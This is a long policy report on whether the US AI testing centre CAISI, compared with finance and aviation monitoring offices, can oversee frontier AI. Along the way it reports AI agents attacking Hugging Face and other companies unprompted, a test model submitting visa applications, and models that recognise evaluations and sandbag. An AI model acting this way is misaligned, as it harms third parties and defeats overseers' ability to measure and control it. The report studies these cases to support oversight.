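CAISI competes with some of the world's richest companies for a small group of potential recruits. The top salary on the main federal pay scale was about $195,000 a year in 2025, and an experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that, much of it in shares.

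Congress anticipated a milder version of this problem at the OFR. The U.S. Code lets the OFR's director set pay outside the normal federal scale, and in fiscal 2025 the office's staff costs were about $305,000 per full-time equivalent. That figure includes benefits and probably some payments to departing staff, so salaries were lower. A similar exemption might still help CAISI keep engineers who would accept only a moderate pay cut, though the agency could not match an offer of shares.

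Some researchers evidently value the work, or the chance to affect policy, enough to accept lower pay for a while. Transformer writes that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Such researchers are less likely to join if the job may not last. Burns lost his within a week, after he had moved house and given up his shares, and anyone who receives a similar offer will know about it.

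Short tours of duty would make it easier for specialists to join. Kratsios wants to bring them in for limited periods, and the OFR's statute already provides for fellowships of up to two years and lets other agencies lend staff to the office without charge. Specialists from industry would know the latest techniques, which matters because testers' knowledge goes out of date quickly. But an office that depended on these temporary staff would lose institutional knowledge every couple of years, so it would need some permanent staff to keep results comparable from one model to the next.

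Tours of duty also worsen conflicts of interest. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a tester who owns shares in a developer must sell them or avoid working on its models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Even a tester who owns no shares may be reluctant to embarrass a developer they expect to return to after two years.

The OFR's law bars employees who have seen confidential data from working for or advising any financial company for a year after they last had access, though the rules may set a shorter period for people who saw little. This stops an analyst from taking knowledge of one bank's positions to another. A similar rule at CAISI would protect developers' secrets, which might make developers more willing to share unreleased models, but it would be much harsher on employees. An economist who leaves the OFR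 can spend the year at a university or another agency and lose little, but an AI researcher who spent two years in government and a third barred from every developer would have missed several generations of models. A shorter ban, or one limited to the companies whose models the person had tested, would make joining less damaging to a researcher's career. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even the narrower ban could cover most of the likely employers.

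## How crises create, revive and bypass these offices

Crises can lead to the creation of monitoring offices, but later shocks mostly have not strengthened the offices that already existed. This counts against the idea that an office gains its mandate and audience in a crisis and loses both in calm periods, although the early history of the Office of Financial Research (OFR) fits that idea well enough. Congress created the OFR after the 2008 crisis, and the Treasury cut it deeply in 2018, when few people feared another one.

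### Why attention comes and goes

The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the environmental movement. For years, only specialists care about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and for a while people believe the government could solve the problem if it tried. Enthusiasm fades once they see what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and public attention shifts to another problem. But Downs noted that the institutions a country creates during the alarm often outlast it.

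In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events. These are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that some kinds of disaster changed policy much more than others. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for more research and safer buildings. No comparable group pressed for change after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. A disaster therefore helps people who already have a proposal and an organisation.

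In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy can stay the same for decades because a small group of agencies, committees and firms usually controls a subject and shares a favourable view of it. Policy changes abruptly when outsiders alter the subject's public image and take it to a different institution, such as another committee or a court. Critics of nuclear power had done much of this before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so people can credit a crisis with a change that was already under way. This account is less favourable to a monitoring office than Downs's, because sudden attention may move a subject away from the people who have been monitoring it.

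### Three shocks in finance

On 17 September 2019 the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, the benchmark for overnight repo loans, jumped from 2.43% to 5.25%. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent about $53 billion that morning to bring rates down. The OFR began its first regular repo collection the following month, but under a rule dating from February, so the spike cannot have prompted it. An OFR working paper, *Anatomy of the Repo Rate Spikes in September 2019* (Kahn, McCormick and colleagues, 2023), later concluded that several pressures had coincided and that information had not passed well between parts of the market. This was a good argument for the OFR's data work, but the paper appeared three and a half years after the spike.

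The pandemic helped the OFR more. In March 2020, investors who needed cash sold Treasury securities so quickly that the market for them nearly stopped working, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them in about a month. Some of the sellers were hedge funds that had borrowed through repos. Within four months, the OFR published *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity* (Barth and Kahn, 2020), which analyzed their role. The panic also made the lack of data on uncleared repos look more dangerous. The OFR ran a new pilot in 2022 and finished its permanent rule in 2024.

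This is the best example of a later crisis raising the OFR's influence, though the office had wanted the same data since 2015. The crisis strengthened its argument, but that achieved little until a new administration was willing to pay for the work.

The pandemic could have given the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) a new task. Most business interruption policies did not cover closures caused by a virus. In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, proposed a federal backstop for such losses, modelled on the terrorism insurance programme that the FIO helps to run. Congress did not pass her bill.

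The bank failures of March 2023 looked like a better opportunity because the administration at the time favoured the OFR. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The senators called on the OFR that spring to use its subpoena power, but it is not known to have issued a subpoena in response.

One reason may be that missing data had not caused the failure. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair, Michael Barr, found that supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. A data office was an obvious answer in 2008, when officials could say they had lacked data, but it is a much less obvious answer when officials already had the data.

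The OFR's budget suggests that elections have mattered more than shocks. Fiscal 2020 began two weeks after the repo spike and included the pandemic panic, yet the office spent less that year than in any other between 2016 and 2025. Spending then rose for four years under President Biden. The increase started well before Silicon Valley Bank failed and ended after President Trump returned. Three shocks and two changes of administration are too few to prove much, but the pattern doesn't fit the theory of crisis and calm well.

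### Cuts in a time of strain

In spring 2026 the Treasury laid off much of the OFR's remaining staff during a slow run on private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks. The funds had lent heavily to software companies, which was part of the cause. The New Republic's *Trump Is Silencing Government Warning Signals of an Economic Crash* quoted Mike Pierce, a former Consumer Financial Protection Bureau official, who expected the next financial crisis to start in private credit. In its latest annual report, the OFR had put banks' loans to lenders outside the banking system at about 7% of bank assets and warned that borrowers might have to sell assets quickly if large lenders stopped renewing repos.

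The New Republic argues that the administration cut the office because bankers dislike hearing about their weaknesses. Its evidence is circumstantial. Senator Ted Cruz, who has tried to abolish the office, received nearly $2 million in campaign contributions from the securities and investment industry between 2019 and 2024. Still, the timing of the cut counts against the idea that financial danger protects a financial monitor.

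Birkland's definition helps explain this. A slow run on private funds is not sudden, and most voters have never heard of private credit. The officials and investors who could see the strain had no single event to show everyone else. This is a serious weakness for a monitoring office. Its job is to notice risks before they become events, so it may be easiest to cut when its work is most useful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

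In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers. The attack did modest harm compared with a bank failure, but it suggested that much worse might follow, and its victim, culprit and date were all known.

CAISI's supporters immediately used the attack to make their case. At a House hearing the day after the disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte said that the attack "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", as FedScoop reported. Weeks earlier, on 25 June, the House Science Committee had unanimously approved his bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The attack strengthened an existing campaign, as Three Mile Island did in the case of nuclear power.

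The attack widened the debate in Congress. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, and wanted to add provisions on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing. Their letter asked agencies to test whether models can escape from sandboxes, the isolated computer environments developers use for experiments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

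CAISI has so far gained only promises of more money. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in November that a bill Obernolte had co-written would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The bill is probably the FRONTIER Act, and the sum is five times the amount in the bill the committee approved in June. Obernolte hoped to pass it before Democrats took control of the House on 3 January. But according to ABC News, the centre's allocation in November was the same as before the attack.

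Some lawmakers also looked beyond CAISI. A November bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Another bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to investigate major cyber incidents, including those that involve AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. More than two dozen House members also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues describe it as partly a rapid-response group, which will use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out why an AI system failed. Members of Congress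 would need such contacts less if they expected CAISI to explain these failures publicly and promptly.

### The White House Accord

President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The Hugging Face incident was one of several causes. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents hacked into other companies, and AI had become a difficult subject for both parties before the November elections.

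The one-page text calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team at each company that checks that the monitoring works and that any problems are fixed, an outside audit, and a board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

These layers resemble the controls that large companies already have for their accounts, and they could catch many faults. An internal team will find it harder to ignore a fault if an auditor will look at the same records and report to the board. But the company chooses the auditor, and nobody can enforce the agreement in court. The accord refers to an "external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording would allow a company to choose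 CAISI, but the accord gives it no reason to.

The signatories also do not fully match CAISI's partners. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. According to the accord, its steps might later become law. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, work that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has done for other industries for decades.

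### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, as outside participants. None of these people works for CAISI or NIST.

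The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that ends on 12 February 2027 unless the government extends it. By then it must report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the force divided the work as follows:

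| Work | Leader |
|---|---|
| Putting the accord into practice | Clayton, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
| Incident reporting and response | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Study of AI risks | Sacks |

The force's work on incident reporting could matter most to a future monitoring office. Michael is to design a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to press accounts of the charter, the force will also study whether the law should require such reports. Its leaders have already told the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

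Without a general federal deadline, it is hard to say what counts as a delay. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But the warning carries some weight because several members of the task force run powerful agencies, though the task force itself has little power. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, and the FTC's chairman is one of his deputies.

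Like the force, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together powerful officials under a cabinet-level chair. Congress gave the FSOC a permanent research office, the OFR, to supply its evidence, but the force has no equivalent. CAISI would be the obvious choice for that role because it has tested dozens of models, but the force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers, to study the risks. CAISI may be contributing privately, and its officials' informal link to the White House would make that easy.

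The force met the accord's six signatories on 3 December. Besides the dates for auditors and board reviews, the companies agreed to form their internal teams by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, CNA reported. If the companies meet the deadlines, the force will have 12 days after 31 January to judge whether the controls work before its term ends. That is too short for any government to assess a new auditing system, so unless a longer-lived body takes over, no one will supervise the accord.

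Democrats have criticised the task force for related reasons. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Gottheimer questioned whether it would protect anyone or was mainly public relations. Both were promoting their own bills, but Trahan is right about the missing legal basis. The argument for a task force is that it can start quickly. This one first met 11 days after Trump announced it, whereas Congress took almost two years after Lehman's failure to create the OFR.

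### Who gains from a crisis

A crisis can strengthen an existing office, create a new body, move decisions to senior officials, or do more than one of these at once.

| Event | Effect on existing monitor | New body | Who took the urgent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | No such office existed | FSOC, OFR and FIO, in 2010 | Treasury and Federal Reserve |
| Repo spike, 2019 | No visible gain | None | Federal Reserve |
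| Pandemic, March 2020 | Better case for the OFR's 2024 data rule | None | Federal Reserve and Treasury |
| Bank failures, 2023 | Pressure to use subpoenas, with no clear result | None | Treasury and bank regulators |
| AI agent incidents, 2026 | More support for CAISI in Congress; no new money by November | Super Intelligence Force | White House |

The evidence for upward movement is the most consistent. In an emergency, somebody has to lend money, close a bank or stop a model's release, and an advisory office can do none of these. The office can still be useful, because the officials who decide need someone to tell them what is happening. But in AI, the White House has also taken over slower work that an advisory office could do after an emergency, such as designing incident reports and studying risks. The restriction on Anthropic's models in June had already shown that officials could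 easily act without CAISI.

New bodies appeared after the two shocks that made people doubt the existing arrangements. Existing offices gained least, though the Chemical Safety Board, which is outside finance and AI, is a partial exception. After the fatal accident at the Longview paper mill in May 2026, a House committee spared the board a deep budget cut. Congress had protected the board before and might have done so anyway, but the board's purpose was easy to see this time because its investigators were already at the mill.

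### What has to be ready beforehand

In a crisis, officials rely on the data, agreements and staff that an office already has. The OFR could not supply a regular series on the repo market in September 2019 because it had not started collecting one. In June 2026, CAISI could help to restore access to Anthropic's models because it had an agreement with the company and staff who could test the new safeguards within days. An office therefore needs to obtain its data and access in calm years, when it has the least political support.

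CAISI also needs a fixed role in the procedure for restricting a model. The Chemical Safety Board did not need permission to open an investigation at the mill, but CAISI has to be invited, and an official with two hours to decide may not think to invite it. A rule requiring the White House to ask CAISI for a written assessment before it restricts a model, or within a few days afterward if there is no time, would add little work and leave the decision with the White House.

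An office also needs to be able to get money quickly after a crisis. The Treasury recalculates the OFR's fees every six months, so a willing Secretary could expand the office soon after a shock. CAISI has to wait for Congress to pass a spending bill, and by then attention may have faded. Birkland's account of earthquake engineers suggests that an office also needs allies who have already drafted a law, a requirement CAISI partly meets. Mendelowitz and his colleagues had a draft for the OFR in 2010, and Obernolte had one for CAISI before the agents attacked.

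CAISI was least prepared to inform the public. In June, about a month before the attack, officials had stopped it from publishing its model reports, so it had nothing new to show reporters and lawmakers when they wanted an independent account of what AI agents could do.

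## The argument for a monitoring office for frontier AI, premise by premise

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI. Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Clark worked for Anthropic, whose models CAISI now tests. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as how accurately a system recognises faces. Monitoring means repeating the measurement so that officials notice when the answer changes. Governments usually convened experts instead, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow. Without regular measurements, officials might not know which subjects needed experts.

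Whittlestone and Clark took one of their examples from facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such audits to be continuous. They also wanted governments to track research, including how much computing power developers were using, so that officials could intervene earlier and with lighter measures than regulation.

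In one respect they asked for less than CAISI now needs. A footnote explains that governments would look only at what an ordinary customer could get and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. But some of the most serious risks now arise before a model has any customers. Brought up to date, the argument for a non-regulatory office has five premises:

1. The government lacks information that it needs about frontier AI.
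2. An office can obtain this information without the power to regulate.
3. The office can interpret the information in time.
4. People with power will act on what the office finds.
5. It is better to learn more before making binding rules.

The last premise makes this an argument for an office instead of a regulator. Someone who rejects that premise could still want the office but would also want rules.

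### Does the government lack information?

AI has often surprised officials. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not mention foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that such surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". In the United States, no federal office receives regular reports on large training runs or on how much AI research is now done by AI systems.

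A sceptic can answer that governments often have the information and fail to use it, as bank supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank. Plenty of data on AI is already public, as Whittlestone and Clark themselves stressed, and developers publish long safety reports. The OFR was created because financial data were missing, but the economist Antonio Coppola told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that data are no longer scarce and that regulators can see balance sheets throughout the system. He overstates this a little, since the OFR only recently began to collect daily data on uncleared repos. Even so, a new AI office could easily produce more reports that go unread.

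The public material is limited because developers choose what to test, use different methods and mostly describe models they have decided to release. Public records of accidents also have gaps. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms from products in use but leaves out near-misses. The premise is therefore true in a narrower form: the government is short of information that someone other than the developer has checked, that allows comparisons between companies, and that covers unreleased models. This is also the information that is hardest to get without the developer's consent.

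### Will developers share it voluntarily?

A company might disclose more to an office that cannot punish it. The best evidence comes from aviation. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board recommended a system for reporting unsafe conditions after a Boeing 727 crashed in December 1974, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started one in April 1975. Aero Crew News' *NASA's ASRS* compares reporting to the FAA with confessing a crime to the police, and says that most people did not use the system despite the agency's repeated promises not to punish them.

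The FAA saw that its enforcement role was deterring people from reporting incidents, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to run the reporting system instead (*Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*). Since 1976, NASA has received the reports, removed identifying details and analysed them (*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). Under the FAA's terms, NASA may not reveal who filed a report, and the FAA may not ask. People who report within ten days also get limited immunity from FAA penalties for inadvertent violations, but not for crimes or accidents. The law names NASA as the recipient of the reports, and the programme's Linda Connell told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that this helped to build trust. The number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997.

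This comes close to an experiment. The same people had a promise of leniency from the FAA both times, and they reported much more once someone other than the FAA received the reports. Some of the later growth in reports must have come from more air traffic and from pilots hearing about the immunity, but the early failure is hard to explain unless people distrusted the regulator.

The aviation case supports CAISI less than it first appears to, though. Pilots report to NASA partly to gain immunity from FAA penalties, which is valuable only because the FAA can punish them. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so CAISI has no comparable immunity to offer developers. Aviation is better evidence for pairing a non-regulatory office with a regulator than for having the office alone.

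Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. A report of a pilot's mistake could have come from any of thousands of cockpits, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of an unreleased model's behaviour might be enough to identify the company. A pilot who admits to misreading an instruction costs the airline very little, while a developer that admits to a dangerous capability may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

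NIST's face recognition tests suggest that companies can keep sharing with a federal office after a finding costs them money. Companies enter the tests voluntarily, and they continued to do so after the critical 2019 report. But buyers consult the results, so a company that does well can win customers. A developer gains much less from a good result in a pre-release test, and a bad one can delay the release. In the closest case in frontier AI, Anthropic reportedly refused to give UK AISI early access to a model after the institute's embarrassing test results. That case is discouraging, but it is weak evidence.

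Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest making sharing worthwhile through a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the others. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go to the government alone. Reciprocity could work well for jailbreaks, since every developer wants to hear about a new technique before attackers use it. But it would offer the least to the company furthest ahead, which has the least to learn from its rivals and whose models the government most needs to see.

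If sharing is voluntary, developers will probably report flaws they want to fix anyway, but not facts that would stop a release. The office may also be unable to tell what is missing. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, describes several kinds of institution that could help govern AI, including an "analyser", which studies information and advises others. When the information is not public, she writes, an analyser depends on whoever provides it to make sure it is complete and accurate.

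### Can the office keep up?

The OFR and CAISI have similar powers of persuasion but very different things to measure.

| | Finance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms to watch | Thousands | A handful |
| What the office measures | Trades, debts and holdings | What models can do, and how well safeguards work |
| Where the facts are | In firms' own records | Often unknown until someone tests for them |
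| Common units | Money, dates, interest rates | Few; tests go out of date as models improve |
| Past disasters to study | Many crises, each different | No catastrophe so far |
| How measurement can mislead | Firms tidy their books before reporting dates | Developers train for the test; models may recognise it |

AI is in some ways easier to monitor. An office can know every frontier developer personally, and it can learn something useful without combining millions of records. Whittlestone and Clark also pointed to research showing that language models improve fairly predictably with training compute, which is why large training runs can serve as an early warning.

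Monitoring AI developers is harder than monitoring banks because a bank's debt is already in its books, while a developer may not know what its own model can do. A subpoena can't produce that information until someone has designed a test, run it and worked out whether a failure came from the model or from the test. Each refusal to cooperate is also more serious because there are so few developers. If one hedge fund in a thousand fails to report, the OFR's totals barely change, but if one of five leading developers refuses, CAISI may miss the most dangerous model of the year.

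Delay is also much more harmful. Suppose that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Over a delay of *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/4). A one-year delay means an eightfold change, so by the time an office reports that models can do two-hour tasks, they can already do sixteen-hour ones. The Federal Insurance Office's figures on homeowners insurance were two years old when the Treasury published them, and the same delay here would mean a 64-fold change. The OFR took almost ten years to get from its first repo pilot to daily reports. The formula gives a factor of about a billion for that period, which is too long to extrapolate over.

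The formula shows how quickly an office must work to keep up, though it doesn't measure risk directly, because a task that is eight times longer isn't eight times as dangerous. If CAISI gets a model promptly and reports within six weeks, task length grows by only about 30% in the meantime. An office that has to propose a data collection, invite comments and wait for clearance will always describe an earlier generation of models.

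### Would measurement create false confidence?

Nassim Taleb told a House subcommittee in 2011 that the OFR's whole project was misconceived, an objection that speed would not answer. In his testimony, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, he argued that a scientist can measure the length of a table because it exists, but nobody can measure a rare future disaster in the same way. The rarer the event, the less data there is on it and the more damage it tends to do.

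He attached a paper in which he raised the daily changes in 43 financial and commodity prices to the fourth power, as statisticians do to see how much extreme moves matter. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest day in about 10,000 would account for roughly 0.6% of the total. For the S&P 500 share index, the day of a crash accounted for 79% of the total over 56 years. An analyst whose data ended the day before would have missed almost four-fifths of the total. For silver, one day accounted for 94%.

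Taleb also claimed that bad numbers do harm even when people know they are bad. He cited an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before passing sentence, and those who rolled a high number gave 50% longer sentences. In another, investors took more risk when a complicated formula gave them the same answer as a simple one. Hackney's *Regulating Through Financial Engineering* (2019) made a milder version of the argument. According to Allen, Hackney criticised the OFR's "belief in knowledge as the prescription for uncertainty" and warned that it could make people overconfident about predicting crises.

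Allen replies that a research office can use models and still distrust them. She wants its analysts to keep asking where the data came from, what happened to the outliers and which assumptions the result depends on. Asking these questions isn't enough by itself if Taleb is right about the judges, who presumably knew that dice are irrelevant to sentencing. Her suggestion to hold people responsible for their conclusions and never let them blame the model is better, because psychologists have found that people accountable for the overall result check a machine's output more critically.

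Another answer is that a forecast of risk can be useful even if it doesn't explain what causes the risk. *Financial Regulation and AI* (Clayton and Coppola, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator can benefit from a tool that only predicts risk. But the tool still has to predict the risk, and Taleb denies that any tool can do this for the rarest events.

Taleb's objection does not apply to much of CAISI's work, which is closer to measuring a table because it tests what is true now. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a particular simulated network by letting it try. The objection does apply when someone turns the test score into a probability of catastrophe. There has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate that probability, so any figure would be largely guesswork, and officials might still anchor on it.

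Even an accurate score can reassure people too much. Banks have long relied on value at risk, the most they expect to lose on, say, 99% of days. As Allen explains, it doesn't measure how much they could lose on the other 1%. Similarly, an attacker who can make 500 independent attempts against a safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. CAISI would do less harm by reporting what it tried and what happened than by giving a model a general grade for safety.

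### What if the model recognises the test?

Some models have written, in their reasoning before answering, that a task looks like a test. A model that recognizes a test may follow its instructions more carefully than it would in ordinary use. It may also perform below its ability on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. This doesn't require anything like a human motive, because training may have rewarded cautious answers in situations that look like evaluations.

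This makes reassuring test results much less informative than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a network during a test, the tester knows it has that skill. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the tester may have given it poor tools, or it may have held back. Taleb's worry about false confidence therefore applies even more strongly here.

Testers can partly address this problem in three ways. They can build tests from real tasks, so that a model has more difficulty telling a test from real use. They can give the model extra training on a dangerous task to find out whether it already had the ability. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour at work. But the last two methods require the model's weights or the company's internal logs, or at least the developer's help. An office that wants trustworthy results therefore needs more than the customer-level access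 that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, which makes it harder to rely on voluntary sharing.

A small, fast office with good access can probably track what models can do. It can't say how likely a disaster is, and it should avoid wording that suggests it can.

### Will anyone act on the findings?

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reported that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but the FAA had not analysed the data well enough or acted in time. Local air traffic controllers and helicopter operators had also warned the FAA. The NTSB counted the failure to review the data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

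The FAA had the data, the warnings and the authority to move the helicopter route, and voluntary reporting in American aviation was almost fifty years old, but the FAA did not move the route. This counts against the idea that information leads to action, and equally against the idea that giving a monitor regulatory power would solve the problem.

The details give more support to the idea of a separate office. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the FAA had mostly reviewed thousands of close encounters one at a time, to see whether someone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. Staff also feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because reports made the facility look bad. An analyst with no rules to enforce might have been more likely to count the encounters and ask why there were so many, though someone at the FAA would still have had to listen. The NTSB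 also found, as FedScoop reported, that limited access to the data had made it harder for others in industry and government to spot the danger.

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw this difficulty. They thought a government could easily create a "measurement body" with no real connection to decision-makers, and recommended starting with small projects that a particular department needed. That should help, because a department is more likely to read the answer to a question it asked. But it also makes the office somewhat less independent. Stix warns that whoever commissions an analysis can shape the result by how they frame the question, and departments rarely commission research into their own mistakes.

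Kolt and colleagues list four things a government body needs to receive reports from developers: security, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. CAISI has technical skill and could improve its security, but it lacks the legal authority to respond. Kolt and colleagues add that different agencies could receive different kinds of information, so CAISI might pass a finding about hacking to a cyber agency, though doing so would not oblige anyone to act on it.

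American officials have been willing to act on AI. They restricted Fable and Mythos within about a day of Amazon's warning, apparently with little attention to CAISI. This premise is the weakest of the five, and better tests would not strengthen it, because it depends on whether officials have to consult the office before they decide.

### Is it better to learn before making rules?

Awrey and Judge (2020) give the best support for waiting, though they wrote about finance. They argue that policymakers regularly have only a fraction of the relevant information, while the procedures for making financial rules assume that the system is knowable, stable and predictable. AI changes faster than finance, so the mismatch should be worse. A rule written for this year's models may burden harmless models next year and miss dangerous ones, and it may be hard to repeal. Stix similarly argues that institutions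 are hard to change once governments have created them and that they limit what governments can do later.

But Awrey and Judge's argument can also be used against waiting. If officials will always have only a fraction of the information, they will never have learned enough. Monitoring can then become a comfortable way to avoid a decision, as the FSOC's habit of advising regulators to keep monitoring a problem shows. Developers have an obvious interest in a long period of study. The philosopher David Collingridge described the dilemma in a 1980 book that Whittlestone and Clark cite: while a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is too entrenched to control easily.

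Whether to wait before regulating depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that a badly designed rule would cost $10 billion, and that a year of study would cut the chance of one from 40% to 20%. Waiting a year would then save an expected $2 billion. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $100 billion and that even a clumsy rule would halve the chance of one. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of a disaster during that year is below 4%. At 2%, waiting costs $1 billion in expected harm, and at 6% it costs $3 billion. Taleb argues that nobody can tell 2% from 6% for an event like this.

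Taleb's own answer was to rely on simple, hard rules that require no forecast, and to make bankers bear the consequences of their mistakes. Some AI rules could also work without a forecast. A company should protect its model weights from theft whatever its next model can do, and the government does not need years of data to require this. But a good rule about which capabilities are too dangerous to release depends on evidence that CAISI is still collecting. Imposing either kind of rule would take a different sort of office from CAISI.

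The need to learn first is therefore a good reason to delay detailed rules about capabilities, but not basic precautions. It is an even weaker reason to delay reporting requirements, because requiring developers to disclose large training runs or serious incidents is one of the ways a government learns.

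## Designs proposed for frontier AI oversight

Lawmakers, AI companies and advocacy groups have proposed several designs for federal oversight of frontier AI. The weakest would make CAISI a permanent office that could still only advise. The strongest would create a regulator that could halt the training of a model. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

### A stronger advisory office

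The smallest change would be to establish CAISI in law, as H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists finding and reducing AI risks and improving coordination between government and industry among the bill's aims. A June 2026 text from the committee would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would keep the initials CAISI. The bill would also require a study of where in government the centre belongs.

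The committee approved H.R. 9363 in June, but the bill seems to have gone no further. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* in mid-September that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. There is no sign of a floor vote on H.R. 9363 since then.

The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not require anyone to act on CAISI's advice. The bill's supporters can reply that permanence has to come first. President Trump ended Biden's reporting requirements by executive order, and he could not abolish an office created by statute that way. But a statute does not guarantee funding. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, even though the law that created it remained in force.

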